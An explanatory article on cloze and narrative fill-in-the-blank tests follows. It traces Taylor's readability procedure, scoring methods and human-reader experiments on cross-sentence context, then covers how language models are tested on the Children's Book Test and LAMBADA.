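# Story-cloze and narrative fill-in-the-blank tests of language models

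## What a cloze task is and how it is scored

In a cloze task, a reader has to restore a removed part of a text, called the gap, from the text that remains, called the context. Teachers have given such tasks to schoolchildren and language learners for about seventy years. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it. The texts are often stories, because following a story seems to require keeping track of who did what and why. The gap may be one word, an event, the ending, or dozens of passages spread over a long text.

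### Taylor's procedure

Wilson Taylor coined the word "cloze" in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1953. He wanted to measure readability, or how hard prose is to read. The usual formulas calculated a score from sentence length, word length and the share of familiar words. Gibbs (1976), in *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device*, lists what such formulas miss, including the reader's knowledge of the topic and pronouns that refer to nothing in particular. The formulas also gave inconsistent results. Gibbs cites a 1973 comparison in which several of them gave *Newsweek* scores ranging from 6.91 to 18.57.

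Taylor's alternative was to delete words from a passage by a mechanical rule, give it to readers, and count how many of the missing words they restored. A higher count indicated a more readable passage. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes the form that became standard. The tester takes a passage of about 300 words, often leaves the first and last sentences whole, and deletes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word from a random starting point. A line of fixed length replaces each deleted word, so the gap doesn't reveal the word's length. Only the original word counts as correct, though small misspellings are accepted.

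Schools already had sentence-completion tests, but their makers chose each missing word to test a particular piece of knowledge. Taylor instead deleted words by a mechanical rule, reasoning that if he removed enough of them regardless of kind, the gaps would represent every kind of word in proportion. He described this as "throwing all potential readability influences in a pot" and sampling the result. In his first studies he deleted words from three passages by three rules: every fifth word, every tenth word, and a random tenth of the words. The rules removed almost entirely different words but produced the same ranking of the passages by difficulty, which also matched the ranking from two leading readability formulas. Three passages can be ranked in only six ways, so this agreement was encouraging but not strong evidence.

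The name "cloze" comes from "closure", a Gestalt psychology term for people's tendency to complete a familiar but unfinished pattern, such as seeing a broken circle as whole. *Getting Closure on Cloze* (McKamey, 2006) quotes Taylor's example from language, "Chickens cackle and ____ quack". Almost anyone fills the blank with "ducks". According to Taylor, the reader first guesses what the whole sentence means and then completes the pattern to fit that meaning.

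Taylor never tested whether readers do this, and later evidence counts against the analogy. McKamey gave 48 learners of English a cloze test along with tests of grammar, reading, vocabulary and closure. Grammar and reading predicted the cloze scores, but closure did not. Taylor also gave a second explanation, which he took from the psychologist Charles Osgood. Language is redundant ("A man is coming this way now" marks the singular three times), and some words follow others far more often than the alternatives do. "Please pass the ____" usually ends in "salt" and hardly ever in "sodium chloride". A reader with enough of these habits could write "ducks" beside "quack" without picturing the scene. Taylor seems to have seen no conflict between the two explanations, but the difference matters a great deal for a machine that learns from the statistics of text.

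Cloze tests were soon used to measure readers as well as texts. Taylor (1956), in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"*, argued that if a readable passage is an understandable one, then scores that measure readability should also measure comprehension. To compare readers, the tester gives them all the same passage. Taylor (1957), in *"Cloze" Readability Scores as Indices of Individual Differences in Comprehension and Aptitude*, reported that readers' cloze scores rose with their scores on a test of knowledge and on the American armed forces' aptitude test. This is weaker support than it seems because, as McKamey points out, cloze scores correlate with almost every language test anyone has tried, including dictation and listening. The correlations therefore don't show which skill produced a cloze score.

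### The choices behind a cloze task

Špetla and Foltýnek conclude that cloze is better understood as a family of procedures than as a single test. These procedures differ in the size of the gap, the rule for placing it, the context available, how the reader answers, and what counts as a right answer.

Where the gaps fall affects scores more than Taylor's early results suggested. In *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, Brown (2002) made five thirty-gap tests from one passage by shifting an existing set of deletions one or two words left or right. He distributed the five versions in rotation among 193 Japanese university students with little English. Under exact-word scoring, the average was 0.72 on one version and 3.50 on another. The ratio between these averages is exaggerated because most gaps were too hard for these students, but mechanical deletion plainly does not produce interchangeable tests.

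The other way to place gaps is rational deletion, which means choosing them by hand for what they test. Its advocates observe that a mechanical rule removes a great many articles, prepositions and similar words, which the grammar of the sentence usually gives back. They prefer to remove words that a reader can recover only from another sentence. (How far ordinary gaps already test reading beyond the sentence was a long dispute among reading researchers.)

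Early testers also tried to keep gaps from affecting each other. Gibbs reports Taylor's finding that when every fifth word was removed, success at one gap was statistically independent of success at the next. MacGinitie found in 1961 that with fewer than four words between gaps, a reader's chance of filling one correctly starts to depend on having filled its neighbour, and the scores become hard to interpret. Recent test designers create this dependence deliberately in stories with many gaps.

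Context can appear on both sides of the gap or, as with a missing ending, only before it. The reader may write an answer freely or choose from a list. Choosing is easier, but someone has to invent plausible distractors, the wrong answers offered beside the right one. Sharing a pool of answers among the gaps can save labour. *SCOP* (2025), a set of comprehension tests for language models, does this with whole sentences. For its expository texts, it removes five sentences from each document and mixes them with two from elsewhere in the paper the document came from.

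There are two main rules for scoring freely written words. Exact-word scoring accepts only the word the author wrote. Taylor applied it strictly in 1957, rejecting synonyms and even a singular in place of a plural. Gibbs reports that studies that also credited synonyms ranked readers and passages in much the same way, so this strictness matters less when the purpose is ranking. The score means little on its own, though, because a reader who restores half the words has not necessarily misunderstood the other half.

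Acceptable-word scoring credits any answer that fits, so someone has to decide which answers fit. Brown had three native-speaking teachers list possible answers for every gap before marking began. During marking, they added an answer when two of them agreed on it, then rechecked the papers they had already marked. A more elaborate variant, clozentropy, weights each answer by how often native speakers gave it in a trial run.

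Neither rule works well for a missing sentence, because two people would rarely write the same one. *What am I missing here?* (2025) therefore scores a model's sentence twice, once for its similarity to the original and once for its fit with the surrounding text, since a sentence can fit perfectly without resembling the original. Tests with longer gaps tend to grade answers for quality instead of counting correct ones. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), twenty models rewrote missing story segments across 9,142 items and averaged 3.80 out of 5.

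### One story, four tasks

An invented story shows how much the choice of gap changes what the reader has to do.

> Omar had never learned to swim. On Sunday his cousin Lena rowed him out onto the lake. A gust blew his hat into the water. He leaned out to grab it and fell in. Lena held out an oar, and he clung to it until she could pull him back on board.

The gap in a cloze task can be a single word, as in "A gust blew his ____ into the water." Exact-word scoring accepts only the original word, "hat", while acceptable-word scoring would also credit "cap" and probably "map". Under either method, a reader can fill the gap using only that sentence. In "He leaned ____ to grab it", grammar alone is almost enough.

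In an event version of the task, the tester reduces the story to what happens to Omar and leaves out one event: he rides in a boat, loses his hat, leans out, ____, clings to an oar. The missing event is that he falls in. Anyone who knows how boating accidents usually go can supply it without knowing anything about Omar.

In the ending version, the reader sees the first four sentences and chooses between the real ending and a distractor. For the same story, changing the distractor can change how much of the text the reader needs. If the distractor is "Omar swam back to the boat with the hat in his teeth," only the opening sentence rules it out, so a reader who has forgotten that sentence has to guess. If the distractor is "Omar decided to repaint his kitchen," the fourth sentence is enough to reject it, even without the opening.

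Finally, a test can remove both the first and last sentences and have the reader write them. One reader restores the non-swimmer and the rescue. Another opens with "Omar swam for his school" and ends with him climbing aboard unaided, hat in hand. Both stories make sense, but the first reader's opening doesn't fit the second reader's ending. These gaps are linked, meaning that whether an answer to one is acceptable depends on the answer to the other. Scoring with a key that lists acceptable answers for each gap separately would pass the bad combination.

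Local coherence is the fit between neighbouring clauses or sentences, as between leaning out of a boat and falling in. Long-range coherence is agreement between parts of a text that stand far apart, such as a fact in the opening and an act near the end. Three sentences separate them in Omar's case, but in a novel it might be three hundred pages. Tapiero describes a large consensus that readers connect each piece of text to the pieces just before it. Whether they connect distant parts depends more on their strategy, the task, or a break in local coherence that sends them looking further back. A tester therefore cannot assume that even human readers will check long-range coherence.

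### Probabilities and chance

A language model can take a cloze test without writing anything. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, describe the training of such models as a "cloze-like task" of predicting the next word, and give "carpet" as an example of a word that a model may handle as "car" plus "pet". Its probability is a product:

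P(carpet | context) = P(car | context) × P(pet | context, car)

The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Suppose that after "He leaned out to grab it and" a model gives "fell" a probability of 0.3, and after "fell" gives "in" a probability of 0.5. Then "fell in" has probability 0.15. Products of many such numbers soon become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. Here the sum is ln 0.3 + ln 0.5 = −1.204 − 0.693 = −1.897, which is the string's log-likelihood. To test a model on two endings, the tester computes the log-likelihood of each ending given the story and takes the ending with the higher value as the model's choice. Extra tokens almost always lower the sum, which puts long endings at a disadvantage, so rules for comparing answers have to account for length.

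A left-to-right model fills a gap using only the text before it, unless the tester inserts each candidate and also scores the text after the gap. Other models are trained to restore masked tokens from the context on both sides, which is closer to what Taylor's readers did.

Psychologists use a human counterpart, cloze probability, the share of people who complete a sentence with a given word. Nair and Oh use a set of 216 sentence triplets in which three beginnings lead to the same word. In one triplet, "glasses" follows "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". The last four words of each beginning are identical, so any difference in how predictable "glasses" is comes from earlier in the sentence. Across the set, people supplied the intended word about 91% of the time after the most helpful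 beginnings, 20% after the middling ones and 1% after the least helpful.

A word's probability under a model is a separate measurement from these human shares, and the two match only loosely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared them on 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least a hundred human answers. In the best-matching model, the correlation was about 0.49, and the model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people had given. The paper used the Pythia models, which are small by present standards, and the larger ones matched people better, so these figures are no guide to the strongest systems.

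A score on a multiple-choice task needs to be compared with chance level, the average score from blind guessing. Chance level is 50% with two endings and 25% with four. In the *SCOP* arrangement, with seven sentences for five gaps, a blind guesser fills any particular gap correctly one time in seven and gets all five right one time in 2,520. Individual guessing scores vary around the average. On a hundred two-way questions, blind guessing can easily produce 58 right answers, so a small margin over 50% on a short test means very little. Chance level is close to zero for freely written words, which is one attraction of open answers.

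### Why a filled gap looked like understanding

The argument that cloze tasks test understanding depends on what McKenna calls their central assumption, that readers can use context to infer what is missing. If that inference requires understanding the text, a correct answer is evidence of understanding. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models, stating that choosing the ending of a four-sentence story requires tracking agents and the causal and temporal development of events.

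That holds only where such tracking is the only way to find the answer. In Omar's story, a reader could fill one gap using grammar, another using general knowledge of accidents, and a third by ruling out a silly distractor. Failure doesn't necessarily show poor comprehension either. Špetla and Foltýnek report Ashby-Davis's 1985 objection that filling gaps is slower than ordinary reading and makes the reader produce language, so someone might follow a text well and still do badly.

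Each design can therefore be judged by the least a reader must do to score well. With the kitchen distractor, the reader only has to read the sentence in which Omar falls in. With the swimming distractor, the reader seems to have to remember the opening. But if the wrong endings across a dataset share similar wording, a reader who has noticed the pattern can score well without reading the story.

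## Whether gaps test reading beyond the sentence: experiments with human readers

By the late 1970s, researchers who used cloze tests to measure comprehension disagreed about how much of the text readers use to fill a gap. Some thought readers fill most gaps from the sentence that contains the gap, so a high score would show a good command of grammar and vocabulary but would be poor evidence that the reader followed the text. Others thought readers routinely draw on other sentences.

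To find out whether gaps test reading beyond the sentence, researchers shuffled the sentences of a passage with gaps, keeping each sentence whole and the same words missing. Some readers got the original order and others the shuffled one. Every gap still had its own sentence around it, so shuffling should lower scores only if readers follow the meaning from one sentence to the next.

### Drop or no drop

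McKamey reviews the experiments, whose results split evenly enough that the argument continued for years. Chihara, Oller, Weaver and Chavez-Oller (1977) removed every sixth word from one passage and every seventh from another, then tested native and non-native speakers on versions with the sentences in their original order and versions with them shuffled. Both groups did worse on the shuffled versions, and the team concluded that cloze is "sensitive to discourse constraints ranging across sentences". Cziko (1978) and McKenna and Layton (1990) also found lower scores on shuffled text. Kibby (1980) and Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin (1982), who tested native speakers, found no significant difference.

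Part of the trouble lies in how the teams prepared their passages. Deleting every fifth word and then shuffling the sentences leaves the gaps unevenly spaced. Shanahan and colleagues solved this by lengthening or shortening sentences so that the number of words in each was a multiple of five. Henk objected in 1982 that this rewriting had probably disturbed the ties between sentences and made the reading task unnatural. If the "intact" passage had already lost some of its coherence, shuffling had less coherence left to remove.

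*The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German* (Markham, 1988) raised the opposite complaint about the study by Chihara's team. The team's shuffled version was a numbered list of separate sentences, sometimes with a gap at the end of one sentence and another at the start of the next. Readers may have done worse because the page looked odd and the gaps were uneven. Cziko had cut passages into segments of 10 to 50 words without regard to sentence boundaries, which broke up the sentences. So each study's flaw biases it towards the result it reported.

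Even with careful preparation, shuffling can also fail to show that a gap depends on another sentence. Suppose the fourth sentence of Omar's story read "He leaned out to grab the ____." A reader needs the sentence about the gust of wind to know that the missing word is "hat". Shuffling moves that sentence but doesn't remove it, so a patient reader will still find it, and the score may not drop at all.

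Mayer's *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance* compared a narrative text with an expository one. Fourth-graders, seventh-graders and university students filled gaps at every fifth word, with two different starting points, which made twelve combinations of age, text and gaps. Sentence order made a significant difference in two of the twelve, and prior knowledge of the topic did so in five. The two results for order are weak evidence that it matters in either kind of text, because chance alone would produce two or more significant results about 12% of the time if each comparison used the usual 5% threshold.

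### How much Markham's null result rules out

Markham tried to avoid the earlier flaws, using two German passages, *Die Riesen und die Zwerge* ("The Giants and the Dwarfs") and *Das Kamel* ("The Camel"), with every eighth word missing. The shuffled versions separated all sentences that had been next to each other, but Markham chose an order that kept the gaps seven to nine words apart, so no sentence needed rewriting. The readers, who ranged from beginners to native speakers, had thirty minutes, a limit meant to stop them from reconstructing the original order.

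The 41 readers of the ordered passages restored an average of 34.0% of the deleted words exactly, and the 43 readers of the shuffled passages restored 31.0%. When Markham also accepted synonyms, the averages were 62.5% and 59.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Markham concluded that cloze "is primarily a sentence-level problem solving task".

The figures don't support so firm a conclusion. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, makes this visible. For the exact scores, the standard deviations were 17.4 and 15.7, so the standard error of the difference is

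√(17.4²/41 + 15.7²/43) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed loss of 3.0 points, from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 10. It is wider than necessary because much of the spread in scores comes from mixing beginners, who averaged 19.6%, with advanced readers, who averaged 51.4%. Markham's analysis of variance separates out the effects of course level and passage, and the remaining variation gives a standard error of about 2.0 and a narrower interval.

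| Scoring | In order | Shuffled | Loss | Rough 95% interval | Interval after allowing for level and passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word | 34.0% | 31.0% | 3.0 | −4 to 10 | −1 to 7 |
| Acceptable word | 62.5% | 59.7% | 2.8 | −7 to 13 | −3 to 9 |

Even the narrower interval for exact words includes both no loss and a loss of seven points, about a fifth of readers' score on the ordered passages. The data do exclude a collapse in scores, which one would expect if most gaps depended on reading the sentences in order.

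The same arithmetic may explain some of the disagreement between studies. If shuffling lowered readers' scores by three points, an experiment as precise as Markham's would show a significant difference only about one time in three. Raising that to four times in five would take around 290 readers instead of 84. With a true effect that small, a handful of modest experiments would produce some drops and some null results even if every passage had been perfectly prepared.

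Another condition in Markham's study provides stronger evidence against the view that readers look beyond the sentence. Markham swapped five sentences from each passage into the other, so that a sentence about the camel might appear among sentences about giants and dwarfs. This removed their original context entirely instead of only reordering it. Under acceptable-word scoring, readers restored 46.1% of the missing words in these sentences, compared with 46.9% when the sentences were in their own passage. The comparison uses only five sentences per passage, and the data are still consistent with a loss of about six points. But the result suggests that the rest of the text contributed little to filling many of these gaps.

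### How much context each gap needs

All these experiments average over gaps, which may hide large differences between them. Readers may be able to fill some gaps using only the words beside them, but need the previous paragraph for others. Brown argued that both camps were therefore right about what they had found and wrong to exclude the other possibility. Grammar within the sentence and ties between sentences both limit which word a writer can use, so deleting words at regular intervals will produce some gaps that test each.

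Brown later noted that a gap doesn't help tell readers apart if they all get it right or all get it wrong, however much context it requires. The gaps that distinguish readers can change with the group taking the test. Brown had given the same cloze test to eight groups and calculated its reliability, the consistency with which a test ranks people, on a scale up to 1. It was 0.95 in the group with the widest spread of scores and 0.31 in the group with the narrowest.

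Estimates of how many gaps test reading beyond the sentence depend heavily on the definition. Kleijn (2018), a dissertation on the readability of Dutch texts, cites two estimates for standard cloze tests. Brown classified 56% to 70% of gaps as cohesive, meaning that the missing word helps to tie the text together, as a pronoun does. Jonz found that an average of 32% required information from outside the sentence. The figures are compatible because a word can refer back to an earlier sentence and still be easy to guess from the sentence it is in. In "Omar lost ____ hat", the word "his" may be obvious to someone who hasn't read the earlier sentences about Omar.

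A more direct method is to vary how much text people see. *Clozing the gap: How far do cloze items measure?* (Trace, 2020) used this method to find the minimum context needed to fill each of 449 gaps. The participants were native speakers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The gaps came from 15 passages that 675 native speakers and 2,246 learners of English had also taken as ordinary cloze tests. *The Influence of Passage Cohesion on Cloze Test Item Difficulty* (Trace, 2023) reports that 100 gaps needed only their own sentence and 72 needed more. The other 277 either called for knowledge from outside the text or allowed several answers. Because only the original word counted as correct, Trace could not determine what context these gaps required.

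Of the gaps that Trace could classify, 42% demonstrably tested reading beyond the sentence, but these were only 16% of all gaps. The first figure therefore doesn't describe cloze tests in general. Still, people could not reliably fill 72 gaps from the sentence alone, which is enough to refute the claim that mechanical deletion tests only reading within the sentence.

Trace (2023) also tested whether properties of the whole passage predicted how hard the gaps were for learners, as they should if filling a gap draws on the whole passage. A program called Coh-Metrix measured how closely the parts of each passage were connected, for example by how much its sentences overlapped in meaning. These measures accounted for about 27% of the variation in difficulty among gaps that required context beyond the sentence and about 6% among those that did not. The difference is in the expected direction,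 but the 27% is probably too high. The procedure picked the three best predictors out of 23 and fitted them to only 61 gaps, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns.

### Choosing gaps by hand

If gaps differ this much, testers who want to measure reading across sentences have good reason to use rational deletion. Alderson recommended it in 1978 after concluding that second-language learners filled mechanically placed gaps mostly by using the clause or sentence around them. In studies from 1982 and 1985, Bachman sorted gaps by the information a reader would presumably need: the clause, the rest of the sentence, other sentences, or knowledge from outside the text. He then tried to include as many gaps as possible that required information from across clauses or sentences.

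The obvious weakness is that Bachman alone judged what each gap required. Kleijn reports that when Jonz repeated the classification, the result was significantly different. In half of the disagreements, Jonz thought the missing word belonged to a fixed expression that readers would know by heart. Markham also objected that if function words such as articles and prepositions are never deleted, the gaps no longer represent the text. That matters for measuring readability in Taylor's way, but a representative sample would include many articles, which are of little use for testing whether a reader connects sentences.

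Two studies asked readers to think aloud while they filled gaps. Sasaki (1996) recorded eight learners of English on a 294-word text with every sixth word missing, and found that most gaps required information from the same clause. Yamashita (2003) recorded twelve readers on a test whose gaps were chosen to require information from other sentences, and these readers referred most often to information from elsewhere in the text. McKamey plausibly attributes the difference to the choice of gaps, but the two studies also used different readers and texts. Readers thinking aloud may also leave out steps they took without noticing.

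Gellert and Elbro (2013), in *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?*, chose gaps that required an inference from the text and offered several words for each. In one item, readers are told that their skin may become dry on a flight and then choose what to bring. "Water" and "ear plugs" are reasonable things to take on a plane, but the previous sentence points to "cream". Among 204 Danish adults, scores on this ten-minute test correlated at 0.84 with scores on a thirty-minute test of comprehension questions. Readers' vocabulary size and ability to decode written words explained only a small part of that correlation.

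A correlation of 0.84 is high, so the two sets of scores share about 70% of their variance. But it supports the cloze test only as far as the question test can be trusted. Kleijn cites several studies in which people scored well above chance on multiple-choice comprehension tests without reading the passage, by using the wording of the questions and general knowledge. Correlations between standard reading tests also range from 0.31 to 0.79. Agreement with such a test is encouraging evidence about reading ability in a broad sense, but it is less informative about whether any particular gap makes readers connect two sentences.

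### The HyTeC-cloze

Kleijn wanted hand-picked gaps that did not depend on one person's judgement, and so developed the Hybrid Text Comprehension cloze, or HyTeC-cloze. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (Kleijn and colleagues, 2019) presented it to language testers. First, the tester marks every word that qualifies as a gap under written rules. The rules exclude words that are easy to guess from the nearby words, including most function words and the endings of stock phrases such as "once upon a ____", and words that nobody could guess, such as numbers and the first mention of a name. Pronouns that refer back and most connectives still qualify.

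The tester then assigns the remaining candidates to different versions of the test by counting them off in order. A 300-word text needs 30 gaps, so if 120 words qualify, every fourth candidate goes into the same version and the text yields four versions. This prevents the tester from choosing between eligible words. A student assistant who knew nothing about cloze followed the rules on three texts and agreed with Kleijn on 96% of the words.

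The team gave 120 such tests to 2,926 Dutch secondary school students. To check that students weren't just guessing from nearby words, Kleijn used a simple statistical model of newspaper text to estimate how predictable each missing word was from the two words before it and the two after it. These estimates explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether students gave an acceptable answer.

This is good evidence that the four nearest words seldom gave the answer away, but it doesn't show that students needed another sentence. Most sentences contain more than four other words, so the rest of the sentence may have been enough. Kleijn's rules don't select gaps by sentence boundaries. HyTeC scores correlated at 0.61 with standardised reading scores and at 0.60 with vocabulary scores, so they followed vocabulary about as closely as reading ability, which leaves the question open too. When Kleijn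 altered the texts, for instance by removing connectives, some of the changes affected only the gaps right beside them.

Scoring is also difficult because people may disagree about which answers fit. HyTeC accepts any answer that fits the whole text. Two judges mark each distinct answer, and a third breaks ties. In a recent Leiden University thesis, van Diermen had 15 raters mark answers to 45 gaps by meaning, and their agreement fell below the usual standards.

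### The deep cloze test

The clearest attempt to require a whole passage comes from Jensen and Elbro (2022), in *Clozing in on reading comprehension*. In their "deep cloze" test, readers choose a word that fits the situation a short narrative describes. One passage has a woman in a hurry. Her bag is in the car, and her ticket, keys and wallet are in her pocket. Her husband runs after her with her ____, and without it she would not have got very far. The choices are a passport, a packed lunch, a shopping list and a USB key. All four fit the sentence with the gap, and the reader has to work out that she is travelling abroad. (Someone who only noticed that tickets go with passports would get it right as well.)

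In a study of 83 adult students, deep cloze scores helped predict scores on a conventional test of global comprehension even after the analysis controlled for sentence-level reading. This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation that deep cloze tests reading beyond the sentence, because the control removes some of what a reader could do one sentence at a time.

Bråten, Haverkamp and Anmarkrud, in *Gaining a deeper understanding of the deep cloze* (2024), followed up with a Norwegian version of 34 passages. Among 90 students in Oslo, those who recognised words quickly and those with better working memory scored higher, and each ability contributed separately. In a second study, 67 students read four texts of about 600 words each on sunlight and health, then wrote a report without looking back. Language background, working memory and prior knowledge together explained 25% of the variation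 in report quality, and adding deep cloze scores raised this to 32%. Students had to connect claims from different texts to write the reports, so the test seems to measure something relevant to understanding longer material, though the students were few and the second study did not control for word recognition.

This evidence settles the dispute for human readers. A gap can test reading beyond its own sentence, and mechanical deletion produces some gaps that do. But a total score on an ordinary cloze test doesn't show how often a reader looked beyond the sentence. Showing that requires evidence about individual gaps. The passages were also short, with two to four sentences each in the deep cloze experiments and about 500 words in Trace's longest. None of these experiments tested whether a reader carries a fact from the opening of a long story to a gap near its end.

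## Missing words in stories: the Children's Book Test and LAMBADA

By 2015, language models had become good at predicting the average word of a text, which depends mostly on the few words beside it. A model could therefore score well while barely using earlier sentences. Researchers then built two tests from fiction that targeted words a model could predict only by using those earlier sentences. The Children's Book Test separated its gaps by type of word, so that good scores on common words such as "on" and "at" could not hide failures on names and nouns. For LAMBADA, researchers instead paid people to check whether filling each gap required more than its own sentence.

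### The Children's Book Test

Hill, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory built the Children's Book Test from 108 books in the free online library Project Gutenberg (*The Goldilocks Principle*, 2015). They chose children's books on the grounds that such books tell a clear story. Each question uses 21 consecutive sentences. The first 20, about 450 words, are the context, and the 21st has one word missing. The model chooses from ten candidates, all of which occur in the 21 sentences. A program draws the nine wrong candidates at random from context words of the same type as the answer.

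In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper is set against women teachers. Cropper then drives her home and is charming. The last sentence is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little", and the answer is "Baxter". The passage has too few names to fill the list of possible answers, so the program added other nouns, such as "fingers" and "spite". Only Baxter and Cropper fit after "Mr.", so a model that uses only that clue has an even chance of choosing correctly. To do better, it has to use the sentences in which Baxter gives the warning.

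The test has separate questions for names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions. Random guessing would get 10% right. Fifteen native speakers tried a tenth of the questions, some with only the last sentence and others with the whole passage. Hill and colleagues also tested LSTMs, a standard design of the time that processes text word by word and carries a running summary forward. They put each candidate word in the gap and had the LSTM calculate the probability of the complete sentence.

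| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, last sentence only | 52.0% | 64.4% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| People, whole passage | 81.6% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8% | 54.1% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| LSTM, whole passage | 41.8% | 56.0% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Best memory network, whole passage | 66.6% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |

The passage raised people's scores by 30 points on names but only 3 on prepositions. It raised the LSTM's score on names by one point. The LSTM beat people on prepositions and nearly matched them on verbs, so it had learned a lot about individual sentences, but it gained almost nothing from the other 20 sentences in the passage.

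The memory network in the last row stores a short window of text around every appearance of a candidate in the passage, then finds the window that best matches the words around the gap. This method scored 66.6% on names but did worse than the LSTM on verbs and prepositions.

Word type is only a rough guide to how much context a gap needs. People correctly filled in half the names without seeing the passage. A reader could also score above chance without the last sentence by picking the candidate that occurs most often in the passage, which is right for 33.5% of the names and 28.1% of the nouns.

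### What models scored without the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested how much of a model's score came from the passage by replacing it with gibberish that contained the candidate words in random places. They trained and tested the Gated Attention Reader, one of the strongest systems for such tasks, on these altered items. Its score fell from 74.9% to 50.6% on names and from 70.7% to 54.0% on nouns. (The paper's table lists the drop for names as 17.5 points, but the difference between its figures is 24.3.) When the model instead had the right passage with an unrelated question, it still chose the missing name 40.8% of the time.

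So the reader scored about two-thirds as high on names without the story as with it. The rest of its score did depend on the story, so the abstract's well-known statement that of the 20 sentences "only the last is needed for comparably accurate prediction" is misleading. That finding comes from a much weaker memory network, which scored 22.6% on names with all 20 sentences and 22.8% with just the last. Always choosing the most frequent candidate would have scored higher. The network made so little use of the passage that removing most of it could hardly lower its score on names, and even so its score on nouns fell from 31.6% to 24.8%. In their discussion, Kaushik and Lipton limit the statement to "some models".

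This asymmetry applies to partial-input checks in general. A high score without the passage proves that many items don't require it, but a score that is equally low with and without the passage may only mean that the model was bad at using it.

Language models soon approached human accuracy on the test. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 chose the right word for 93.3% of missing nouns and 89.1% of missing names, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A newer estimate of human accuracy was 96% for nouns and 92% for names. In 2020, OpenAI dropped the test from its evaluation of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, because almost all of it was in the training data.

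### LAMBADA's filter

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, pointed out a weakness in the Children's Book Test that sorting by word type could not fix. People who checked a sample of the items for Hill's team could often guess the missing word from the last sentence alone, and in about a fifth of cases they couldn't guess it even with the passage. For LAMBADA (short for "LAnguage Modeling Broadened to Account for Discourse Aspects"), Paperno's team wanted only words that people could guess from the passage but not from the last sentence alone.

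They cut passages from unpublished novels, so that knowledge of famous books would be of little help. Each passage has a context of 4.6 sentences on average, followed by a target sentence whose last word is missing, and comes to about 75 tokens in all. The solver gets no list of candidates. A passage had to survive four steps:

1. Four simple language models calculated the probability of the missing word. If any of them gave it 0.00175 or more, about 1 in 570, the team threw the passage out.
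2. One person read the whole passage and guessed the word. A wrong guess eliminated the passage, which happened to 84–86% of those that reached this step.
3. A second person did the same, which eliminated another 6–7%.
4. Up to ten other people saw only the target sentence and had three guesses each. If anyone got the word, the passage was out. This removed a further 3–5%.

Only the exact word counted as correct, as in Taylor's scoring. The team considered accepting synonyms but found it impractical to judge them for more than 200,000 passages. About one passage in 25 passed the human screening, leaving 10,022 at an average cost of $1.24 each.

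The elimination rates show how often researchers could go wrong when they chose gaps for human tests by hand, using their own judgement of what context a reader would need. Of every 100 passages, the first reader solved about 15, and the second confirmed eight or nine of those. In the last step, someone guessed about half of the confirmed words from the sentence alone, even though language models had already screened out the easiest ones.

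In one surviving item, a couple talk about how frightened they were of losing a baby they hadn't planned. The man then asks, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ____?" Two readers in a row wrote "miscarriage" after reading the conversation, though the sentence alone could end in many ways.

### Why the first scores were close to zero

None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested predicted more than 0.1% of the final words correctly, and the LSTM predicted none. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%. To show that the models were not simply bad, the team drew a control set of unfiltered passages from the same novels, and the LSTM predicted 21.9% of the final words in that set.

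The models' zeros are poor evidence of how hard the passages were to understand, because the first step of the filter had removed every word to which simple language models gave a probability of at least 1 in 570. A word below that threshold is hardly ever a model's top choice. The team tested models other than the four in the filter, but some were of the same general kinds and had been trained on similar novels, so they tended to miss the same words. Paperno and colleagues acknowledged this problem with LAMBADA, writing that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design".

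### What copying earns

The human steps also favored words that had already appeared in the passage. The missing word occurs earlier in over 80% of LAMBADA's items, compared with less than 15% of the passages that went to the human readers. To be kept, a passage had to suggest the missing word so strongly that two strangers would write exactly the same one, and few things suggest a word as strongly as having just used it. Names fit these conditions especially well, because nobody can guess "Gabriel" from a sentence that doesn't mention him, but the name is an obvious choice in a scene where he is talking. Names make up 48% of the answers, and every one of them appears in its passage.

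Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, saw that a system could therefore treat LAMBADA as a task of copying the right word from the passage. They collected 1.8 million training passages whose last word had already appeared in the passage, and trained several systems that could answer only with words from the context. They also measured how well cruder copying methods would score.

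| Strategy | Correct on LAMBADA |
|---|---|
| LSTM of Paperno and colleagues, any word in its vocabulary | 0% |
| Random capitalised word from the passage | 7.3% |
| LSTM of Chu and colleagues, content words from the passage only | 9.2% |
| Most frequent content word in the passage | 11.7% |
| Gated Attention Reader with added features, words from the passage only | 49.0% |
| Perfect copying | about 83% |

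Copying by a fixed rule scored very low, so most of the reader's 49% came from choosing the right word to copy. But a solver can sometimes narrow that choice without knowing what the conversation is about. In one item, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery speak in turn before the line "And Polish, to boot," said ____. Picking one of the three names at random is right a third of the time, and ruling out Flannery, who has just spoken, raises the chance to a half.

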